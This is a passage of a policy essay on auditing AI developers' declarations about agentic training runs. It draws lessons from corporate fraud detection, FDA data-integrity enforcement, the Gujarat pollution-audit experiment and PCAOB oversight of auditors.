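The percentages for each person are invented, and people's real chances of reporting probably aren't independent, because managers would choose loyal people for a secret run and one dismissal can frighten everyone. Many people at Ranbaxy must have known about the false test dates, yet the FDA began its investigation only after Thakur came forward. A manager who has AI agents write the training tasks, launch the job and fill in its record needs fewer human helpers, which leaves fewer people who could report the run.

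But people can have useful evidence without knowing the whole secret. A contractor who builds forty-step software tasks, a cluster administrator who sees an unfamiliar job and an engineer who receives an unexpectedly capable checkpoint may each know one part of it. They can't tell that what they saw contradicts the developer's declaration unless they have read it. The developer should therefore have to circulate the declaration, with its definition of agentic reinforcement learning, to all technical staff and to the contractors and cloud providers involved in training. Suppliers and customers provided about a third of the tips in the ACFE survey, so a reporting channel open only to employees would miss some useful witnesses.

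Even so, a run by three people and a few agents might never produce a tip. An auditor shouldn't treat a lack of tips as evidence that a small, secret run didn't happen, and the outside meter remains the better test for such runs.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

To estimate how many frauds go undetected, researchers need a group of companies that were examined much more closely than usual for a reason unrelated to their own honesty. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of America's large listed companies. When the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems. Investors and journalists were also suspicious of these companies.

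The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the collapse was unexpected, the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.

The calculation requires two assumptions. Fraud must have been equally common in both groups before the collapse, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The share of frauds that normally comes to light is then:

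share detected = rate found at other companies / rate found at former Andersen clients

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, make a good example. The study left out simple clerical errors. Its results imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients had restatements, or 14.4 per cent, compared with 117 of the 2,404 others, or 4.9 per cent. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 34 per cent. The study made the same calculation for three other measures:

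| Measure of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities frauds that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues consider auditor-exposed frauds and restatements the most reliable measures, because new auditors were best placed to find these problems. From the two measures together, they estimate that 33 per cent of fraud is detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. On that basis, about 10 per cent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

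If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share detected is lower than 33 per cent. The study cites an estimate that about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm and may have been reluctant to expose old mistakes. If the scrutiny exposed only two-thirds of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the share normally detected would be 22 per cent.

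The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups is easier to doubt. If Andersen had been a lenient auditor and its clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the true share detected would be 50 per cent. The study compared the groups before the collapse on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But four of those measures count misconduct that had come to light, and a lenient auditor would keep those counts low. The other four are based on the M-score and F-score, which are weak predictors of fraud.

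The study also repeated the comparison for misconduct detected from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. This result makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were inherently more dishonest, but it can't rule out leniency by Andersen, because by then all of those clients had other auditors.

The estimate also rests on few cases. Auditors exposed 21 frauds, seven at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. With two fewer at the Andersen clients, the estimate would rise from 29 to 41 per cent. None of the measures proves intent to deceive. A cautious new auditor may have demanded corrections that the old one could honestly have thought unnecessary, which would make the undetected share look too large.

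The estimate has also changed over time. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, put the share of fraud detected at one quarter and the share of large companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. The published figure for companies engaged in fraud, 10 per cent, is at the lower end of the 10 to 18 per cent in previous research, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. A large part of corporate fraud at that time seems to have stayed hidden, perhaps more than half. There is no basis for applying the one-third figure to AI training, because the records, the auditors and the methods of cheating are all different.

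### Why warning letters don't give a detection rate

No similar study exists for falsified drug records, so people often turn to counts of FDA warning letters. In *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025) reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs that the agency posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025, and found data integrity concerns in 15 per cent of them. The share was 60 per cent for sites in India, 21 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States.

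These are shares of the letters, and the FDA sends letters only to firms where it has already found significant violations. To calculate a detection rate, we would need to know how many firms falsified records, including those the FDA never caught. Suppose 20 plants in one country and 100 in another falsify records, and the FDA catches ten in each. Plants in each country get ten letters, but the detection rate is 50 per cent in the first country and 10 per cent in the second. Differences between countries also reflect which plants the FDA chose to visit and how thorough its inspectors were.

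The share also depends on what the reviewer counts as a data-integrity problem. Other reviews find a far larger share because they define the term more broadly. Of the 85 letters, 22 cited § 211.192, the rule on reviewing production records and investigating discrepancies. A reviewer who counted every such failure would report a share of at least 26 per cent, or about 41 per cent if none of those 22 letters were among the original 15 per cent. Neither percentage shows how common forgery is, because a firm can break this rule through careless review without forging a test result.

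### Planting false records

An AI regulator could copy the logic of the Andersen study without waiting for a scandal. It could pick some jobs at random and audit them far more deeply than the rest, by re-running them, interviewing staff and reading all of the model's attempts. If the deep audit found eight false records per 1,000 jobs and the ordinary audit found two, the ordinary audit would be catching at most about a quarter of the false records. Random selection would justify the assumption that the two groups were equally honest. But this works only if false records are fairly common. If the developer has one false record among 2,000, there will probably be nothing to compare.

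Planted records avoid that problem, because the regulator knows how many there are. Security agencies test airport screening in a similar way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The suggestion earlier of planting disguised jobs to test examiners can be extended to the whole audit:

1. A small test team, with the consent of a few people at the developer, prepares false records of each kind. It leaves some jobs off the list, gives others a false description and alters the logs of others after they finish.
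2. Before the audit, the team gives a sealed list of the planted records to an official who takes no part in it. Otherwise the developer could later excuse a real falsification as part of the test.
3. The auditors carry out their normal work on the planted and genuine records together.
4. The official opens the list and counts how many planted records the auditors caught, separately for each kind.

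The team should also record where the audit failed. If the auditors never selected a mislabelled job, they need a better sampling plan, but if they examined it and accepted the label, they need more time or training. For an omitted job, the team can check whether the meter showed a gap and whether anyone investigated it.

A trial needs a fair number of planted records to give a useful answer:

| Planted | Caught | Estimated detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
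|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–70% |

One developer could hardly plant 100 convincing records in a year, but a regulator could combine trials from several developers if their audits were similar.

Once the detection rate has been measured, the regulator can use an audit's findings to estimate how many false records exist. If auditors catch 60 per cent of the planted records and also find three false records that weren't planted, the best estimate is that there are five of these in total. If they find none, the regulator still can't conclude that none exist, because the audit would miss a single false record 40 per cent of the time.

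The planted jobs have to resemble what a determined cheat would do. Small test jobs would give a poor estimate of the chance of catching a run of 100,000 accelerator-hours, especially by metering. A full-sized planted run would be expensive, and a genuine agentic run would break the promise that the audit is meant to check. The team could instead take a large permitted job and replace its description with a false one, or leave it off the list given to the auditors. To imitate agentic training itself, it could train a small stand-in model and delete it afterwards. Auditors who know that a trial is under way may work harder than usual, so the regulator should plant a few records every year without announcing when.

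The same trial could test the reporting channel. A volunteer on the developer's staff would send a tip about one of the planted jobs, and the test team would measure how long the recipient took to understand it and secure the evidence. This would show whether a tip like Thakur's would lead to action within days or sit unread, but not how many real witnesses would come forward.

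## Choosing and supervising the auditor

Planted records show how many false records an auditor can find, but not whether the auditor would report one that wasn't planted if the developer paid the fee and could hire someone else next year. That depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who checks the auditor's work.

### Three arrangements

Drug inspectors work for the state. The FDA decides which plants they visit, and a plant can't replace an inspector it dislikes. Financial auditors work for private firms that the audited company hires. American law requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to hire a listed company's auditor, but the company still pays the auditor and can change auditors. Under a third arrangement, a regulator assigns private auditors at random and pays them from a common fund.

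| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspector | The regulator | The state | Depends on public budgets and on the inspector's diligence |
| Auditor hired by the firm | The firm | The firm | Bad news may cost the auditor a client |
| Assigned auditor | The regulator, by lot | A common fund | The auditor may do little work unless someone checks it |

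State inspection avoids the conflict of interest, but the record of the two FDA inspectors who never found a problem in India suggests that it doesn't guarantee good work. The High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits in 1996 because it thought state inspections were failing. The private audits failed too, and economists later used them to test the third arrangement.

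### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Under the court's scheme, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor every year. A team visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

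Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator didn't believe the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

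The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the plants did not pay.
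3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced back-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

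Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-check readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These readings let the researchers measure how far ordinary auditors had falsified their reports.

The clearest example is fine dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported only 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, so the auditors had probably written down a safe, plausible number without measuring anything.

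Across all pollutants, the reforms removed most of the false reporting. The percentages below follow from the study's regression estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reforms changed how individual firms reported, not just which firms did the audits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Some false reporting continued under the reforms. Auditors at reformed plants still placed 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

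### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

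The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the reductions, and a likely reason is that the regulator penalised them far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

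The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and the estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which change did the work

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Even with back-checks, auditors would have a reason to be lenient if plants could still choose the most lenient one.

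Limited evidence is available on individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But all the reformed plants got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused part of the increase. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants. A regulator that copied only the random assignment would have no experimental result to support that choice.

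The study also covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

### Back-checks for training records

A back-check suits training records well in one respect, because the second team can examine exactly the same logs, code and checkpoints as the first. Pollution, by contrast, changes between visits, so two honest auditors can get different readings. To make this possible, the auditor would have to hand over a hashed copy of everything it relied on, and the developer would have to keep the checkpoints until the back-check was over.

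Random back-checks, in which a second team re-examines some of the jobs an auditor has approved, are good at exposing lazy auditors but poor at exposing one corrupt decision. If the team re-examines a random 20 per cent of the jobs and the auditor approved ten without reading them, it has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of picking at least one of the ten. If the auditor checked every job carefully but agreed to overlook the single mislabelled run in the running example, the team has only a 20 per cent chance of picking that run. The team should re-examine all the largest jobs as well as a random sample of the rest.

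An accuracy bonus would also need careful design, because paying auditors for each record they report as false would encourage unfounded accusations. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors when their readings agreed with an independent measurement, so they gained nothing by overstating a plant's pollution.

Random assignment and back-checks don't help with omitted runs, because they can't improve a report that nobody files. About 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year, and the results suggest that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file.

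### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron and Arthur Andersen collapsed, the United States continued to let companies hire their own auditors but created the PCAOB to supervise those auditors. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine based on risk and some at random.

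The most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected, but warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated.

The combined rates for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

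| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5 per cent, PwC 9 per cent and KPMG 13 per cent. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse, at 34 and 33 per cent. Inspectors also found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

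George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20 to 8 per cent at one in 14,000. EY's rate had been 37 per cent two years earlier. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC, which oversees it, may have removed findings after firms challenged them. He points out that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, although all four had the same date the year before. He concedes that he is speculating, because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports secret.

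Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so the published deficiency rates don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient, and they can change when the selection method changes. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid this problem by also inspecting a random sample every year and publishing those results separately. It could also publish the number of findings it withdrew after a challenge, without naming the clients.

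### When auditors falsify their own records

An inspector who arrives a year after an audit relies on the auditor's working papers, which record the tests and evidence. Auditors have reasons to improve these papers after the audit, so the PCAOB has a standard for them, AS 1215.

Under AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the working papers what the team did, what it found and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB has cut the time allowed for assembling the final file from 45 days after the audit report to 14. After that, the firm can't delete anything from the file, and if it adds material, it must record the date, who prepared the addition and why. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

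These rules resemble the FDA's rules for laboratory data, and auditors have broken them in similar ways. In 2016 the PCAOB found that Deloitte's Brazilian firm had issued false audit reports, altered working papers before an inspection, and tried to mislead investigators. Some senior partners took part.

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections and hired people who had worked at the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, some from a person still at the PCAOB. They reviewed the papers for those audits again and revised some of them to reduce the chance of a bad result. In its 2019 case against the firm, the SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, including exams on professional ethics, and that some had changed server settings to lower the pass mark.

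A leaked list of the audits due for inspection does more damage than a single altered file, because the firm can polish only the listed audits and inspectors will conclude that its others are equally good. Leaks would be a greater danger in AI training, because a regulator would probably recruit from the few developers and audit firms that understand the logs, and its staff might later return to them. The safeguard against developers altering records after a draw would also work for auditors, who should send the regulator a hash of their working papers before a computer draws the audits to be back-checked.

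### The PCAOB after 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members, leaving one member from the previous board (SEC, 2026). The same month, it cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). Staff numbers fell by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant.

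Enforcement slowed even earlier. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. The earlier cases accounted for more than 98 per cent of the year's penalties. Cases take long to prepare, so a new chair's first few months may not reflect a lasting policy.

By late 2026 the PCAOB was still setting standards, inspecting firms and bringing cases, but it planned to change its inspections. A board member says in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that the board will focus more on firms' quality-control systems and reserve enforcement for significant violations. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes staff papers on moving away from an "engagement-centered" model, in which inspectors mainly examine individual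 audits.

Audit firms' quality-control systems deserve attention because a weakness in one can affect hundreds of audits. The PCAOB has a useful way to get firms to fix such weaknesses. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm hasn't dealt with them satisfactorily within 12 months, and it did this in two cases in September (PCAOB, 2026). But Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications and rotation didn't stop auditors from inventing readings. Repeating individual measurements exposed the false readings, so a supervisor of AI auditors should still examine individual audits.

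The SEC is recruiting staff for its own group to handle enforcement against auditors. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*, the group will look for fundamental failures, such as an audit without the required second reviewer, and won't second-guess auditors' judgments. The SEC hasn't said it intends to take over the PCAOB's enforcement work.

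*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units in November 2026, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit. The PCAOB's authority covers the auditors of listed companies and brokerage firms, so despite its name the unit doesn't supervise audits of AI training. Only Congress could extend that authority to training declarations.

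### Proposals for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Independent private auditors would verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and compare their practices with the developers' own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would get confidential access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, internal records and staff, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance.

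The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

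Readers can use this scale to judge how much trust an audit deserves. A developer that passed a second-level audit could still have lied about one training run. The fourth level seems stricter than financial auditing, which provides only reasonable assurance. A regulator might have to accept similar assurance for a training declaration, with a published estimate of the chance that the audit would miss a run of a given size.

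Brundage and colleagues also want audit opinions to expire when the facts behind them change. That matters less for a declaration about last year's training than for a claim about a model's present behaviour, because past training doesn't change. An opinion on a declaration should instead lapse if new evidence appears, such as an undeclared checkpoint.

The Gujarat evidence would support a stronger position on payment than the proposal takes. The proposal recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, that standard contracts make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and that alternatives to payment by the developer be studied urgently. It doesn't make central payment a condition of auditing, so the conflict of interest could become established before anyone has tested an alternative in AI.

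Brundage and colleagues would have a body modelled on the PCAOB oversee the auditors, with power to withdraw their accreditation. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that simply publishing auditing standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and auditors may end up with many inconsistent standards that nobody follows. It calls for a permanent board to keep the methods up to date. For training declarations, such a board would have to decide, for example, how many tool calls make a task agentic, and revise the number when developers began designing tasks to stay just below it.

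*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is more sceptical. It compares audit systems in finance, the environment, health and other fields, and finds that they differ greatly in who may audit, what auditors can see and what happens afterwards. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the developers and users of algorithms accountable. The results depend on how the institutions around the audit work and whether outsiders can take part effectively. The evidence from Gujarat supports this conclusion, since the same audit firms produced false reports under one set of rules and much more accurate ones under another.

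The PCAOB's recent history also shows that a standards board can lose its members and part of its budget within a month, even if its standards are good. A sudden change of direction would be harder if members served long terms ending in different years and the law limited the grounds for removing them. A budget set by formula instead of yearly approval would also help. However, these protections would make an incompetent board hard to replace.

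### Legal duties in 2026

Some American laws and agreements in 2026 call for outside auditors of AI developers, but a duty to hire an auditor doesn't by itself give that auditor access to training logs. An audit requirement such as Illinois's SB 315 would be useful for a training declaration only if it specifically required the auditor to examine the job list, the settings history and the checkpoints. California's auditor registry addresses who the auditors are, not what they can inspect.

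The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord is voluntary, so it can't compel any of them to hand over training records.

### Few clients and few experts

The big accounting firms have thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. An AI auditor might have only three or four, and losing one could mean laying off a quarter of its staff. Having the audited company pay the auditor is therefore likely to create a stronger conflict of interest in AI than in finance.

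The number of people needed is not the main obstacle. One person could examine 100 well-chosen jobs in about a year, at 20 hours each. Auditing five developers the size of the one in the running example would therefore take five people, and re-examining a fifth of the jobs would take one more person. Leading developers run far larger clusters, and site visits and re-runs would add work, but a modest public body could still employ enough people.

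Finding suitable people is harder. Ordinary IT auditors can check logins, approvals and totals, but recognising a disguised agentic run requires experience of building or studying similar training systems. Most people with that experience have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or own shares in one. Banning auditors from joining a developer for two years after an audit would reduce the risk that they go easy on a future employer, but it would put off good candidates unless the regulator paid them during that time.

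Random assignment is difficult with so few audit firms. If there were four and two were excluded for recent ties to the developer, the developer would have an even chance of guessing its auditor. The regulator could assign individuals instead. From 30 qualified people, it might exclude ten with ties to a particular developer and draw a team of four from the other 20. There are 4,845 possible teams, so the developer could hardly prepare for a particular one. It could still try to win favour with all 20, for instance by offering them well-paid consulting work, which the rules would have to forbid.

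If the regulator drew a new team every year, each team would have to learn the developer's systems, and more people would see its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's books. For AI, the regulator could assign each team for three years, replace one or two members each year, and have a separate team do the back-checks.

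A private audit team would still lack the FDA's legal powers. If a developer refused to let the team into a data centre, the team could only report the refusal. The regulator should therefore keep a few inspectors of its own, with the right to enter sites and copy records, and send them when a developer obstructs an assigned auditor.

A levy on developers could pay for the assigned teams. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a similar fee on listed companies and brokerage firms, although that money pays for supervising auditors, not for the audits. Suppose the six people cost $400,000 each, including overheads, and the five developers use 10 million accelerator-hours each. The levy would be $2.4 million divided by 50 million hours, or about five cents per accelerator-hour. The regulator should charge it on metered hours, because a levy on declared hours would give developers another reason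 to leave jobs off the list.

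## Responding when records prove false

Suppose an assigned audit team re-runs part of a job, questions the engineer who submitted it, and concludes that the developer mislabelled an agentic run as an evaluation. The regulator then has to decide what the developer must repair, which models it may keep using, and how much it should pay. Drug regulators already have experience with these decisions, because in drug law a bad record is itself a breach.

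### The adulteration rule

Section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*) makes the batch record enforceable. It treats a drug as "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it did not conform to CGMP. A drug that contains filth is also adulterated, but Congress added the manufacturing test in 1962 as a separate ground, so the regulator doesn't need to find a defect in the drug itself.

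Shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is a crime, even if nobody intended to deceive. But prosecutions are uncommon. TRAC's *Sec. 331. Prohibited acts*, a page of federal enforcement data, counts 32 so far in the 2026 financial year under the section that forbids such shipments. That section also covers food, medical devices and cosmetics. The FDA more often uses the rule to justify warning letters, import bans and court-supervised agreements.

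Under a matching rule for AI, a training job would be in breach if the developer had no complete and true record of it, whatever the resulting model could do. In the running example, the regulator would only have to show that the job labelled as an evaluation was not one. It would not have to prove that the run made the model dangerous, which could take years and might be impossible.

Nobody should be allowed to release or further train a checkpoint whose record is false or missing, or any checkpoint descended from it. Otherwise a developer could accept the penalty for a false record and keep what the run produced.

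The penalty for a missing record must be as severe as the penalty for the worst violation it could have revealed, so that no developer gains by losing an incriminating log. But honest developers lose logs too, so they should be able to rebut the suspicion with other evidence, such as surviving checkpoints or a cloud provider's records.

The main objection to such a rule is that it applies too broadly. A developer with thousands of jobs will always have some defective records, and a regulator that could halt a model over any of them could easily single out developers it disliked. Drug law has the same problem and relies on the FDA's restraint, which can go too far. GAO found in 1998 that the FDA often reclassified the results of foreign inspections as less serious during its internal review, and was then less likely to go back and check that the plant had fixed the problems. A rule for training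 records could itself distinguish minor errors from serious ones. For example, a developer that found a clerical error and corrected it openly within a month would face no penalty, but an error that hid a forbidden run would never count as clerical.

### Obstructing an inspection

A firm with damning records might prefer to turn the inspectors away. Since 2012 the act has closed that route by treating a drug as adulterated if the plant delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA's *Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples, and most of them have a close equivalent at a training cluster:

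| At a drug plant | At a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Leaving the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time | Keeping inspectors in the lobby while administrators stop jobs |
| Halting production so that the inspector can't watch it | Pausing all training for the length of the visit |
| Removing columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over | Exporting the job logs without the number of tool calls |
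| Locking a worksheet so that the FDA can't search or sort it | Supplying the logs as images of pages |
| Ignoring a request for records | Ignoring a request for records |

The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delays to an inspection. A plant can require an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, and it can take longer to produce records if there are very many of them or they are stored elsewhere. A developer could likewise take a few minutes to confirm that the inspectors are genuine, or insist that they read code on a secured computer, but neither would reasonably justify a day's delay.

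The drug law's limits on inspection would be a poor model for AI. The FDA's right to inspect does not extend to some kinds of research data, or to financial and pricing data. Nearly everything a developer does on a training cluster could be described as research, so an AI law with the same exemption would leave inspectors with few records to examine. Inspectors would also need records of payments to suppliers to look for undeclared computing power.

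### The Application Integrity Policy

A scandal in the generic-drug industry led to the FDA's strongest response to false data. A House subcommittee began investigating in July 1988, and the scandal became public the following year. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reports that by July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic-drug companies and that 11 companies had falsified data in their applications.

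The agency had approved drugs on the strength of that data, and it had no quick way of telling which of a dishonest company's other applications were sound. Its answer, now called the Application Integrity Policy, was to stop reviewing a company's applications until the company had shown that its data were reliable. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, the manual for its staff, sets out the procedure:

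1. The FDA finds a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of a firm's data. The acts can be fraud or bribery, but also repeated errors from incompetence.
2. The FDA writes to the firm and stops scientific review of the affected applications, which may be one, some or all of them. Applications that the firm files later can be caught too.
3. FDA investigators work out how far the problem extends. The firm hires a qualified outside consultant to look for every wrongful act, and the FDA receives the consultant's reports at the same time as the firm.
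4. The firm withdraws questionable applications. If it wants to replace false data, it has to file a new application, and its chief executive or an equivalent official certifies that the new one is true.
5. The firm commits in writing to a corrective plan. It removes everyone who was or may have been involved from authority over matters the FDA regulates, though it need not dismiss them.
6. The FDA inspects again. If the firm has done the audit and carried out the plan, the agency resumes review of all the affected applications together.

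Companies and trade associations objected to much of this when the FDA proposed it. The agency answered them in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). Several wanted the FDA to prove intent to defraud before it stopped a review. The agency refused, because sloppy data can be as unreliable as invented data. It also refused to wait for a criminal conviction.

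The sharper dispute was over which applications the FDA should hold up. Companies argued that it should hold up only those in which it had found wrongdoing. The FDA replied that, in its experience, every company caught giving gratuities to FDA employees later turned out to have submitted fraudulent data as well, and that when it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it usually found them in others. It would keep an investigation narrow if one person was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few applications.

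That experience came from companies already under suspicion in one scandal, so the same pattern may not hold elsewhere. It is still a good reason not to treat the first false training record as an isolated case. An auditor who finds one should examine the other jobs the same people submitted or approved, the jobs that used the same altered logging code, and the whole chain of checkpoints.

The FDA has said it would not accept findings from any firm's consultant without investigating further itself. It was responding to a comment about a consultant who had missed false statements in generic-drug applications. A consultant chosen and paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest that undermined the pollution audits in Gujarat, so an AI regulator should choose the consultant and bill the developer.

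### How often the FDA has used it

Gibbs (2005), a lawyer writing in a trade magazine, called the policy powerful but still relatively unknown, and warned that it was catching makers of medical devices as well as drugs. Six of the 11 firms in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* are device makers, and five of the 11 have gone out of business as far as the agency knows. The list's revision history shows five additions since April 2003:

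| Firm | Added | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products Corporation | March 2004 | September 2005 | 1.5 years |
| PLUS Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | 3.4 years |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | 5.3 years |
| Ranbaxy (Paonta Sahib) | February 2009 | Still listed | Over 17 years |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10.2 years |

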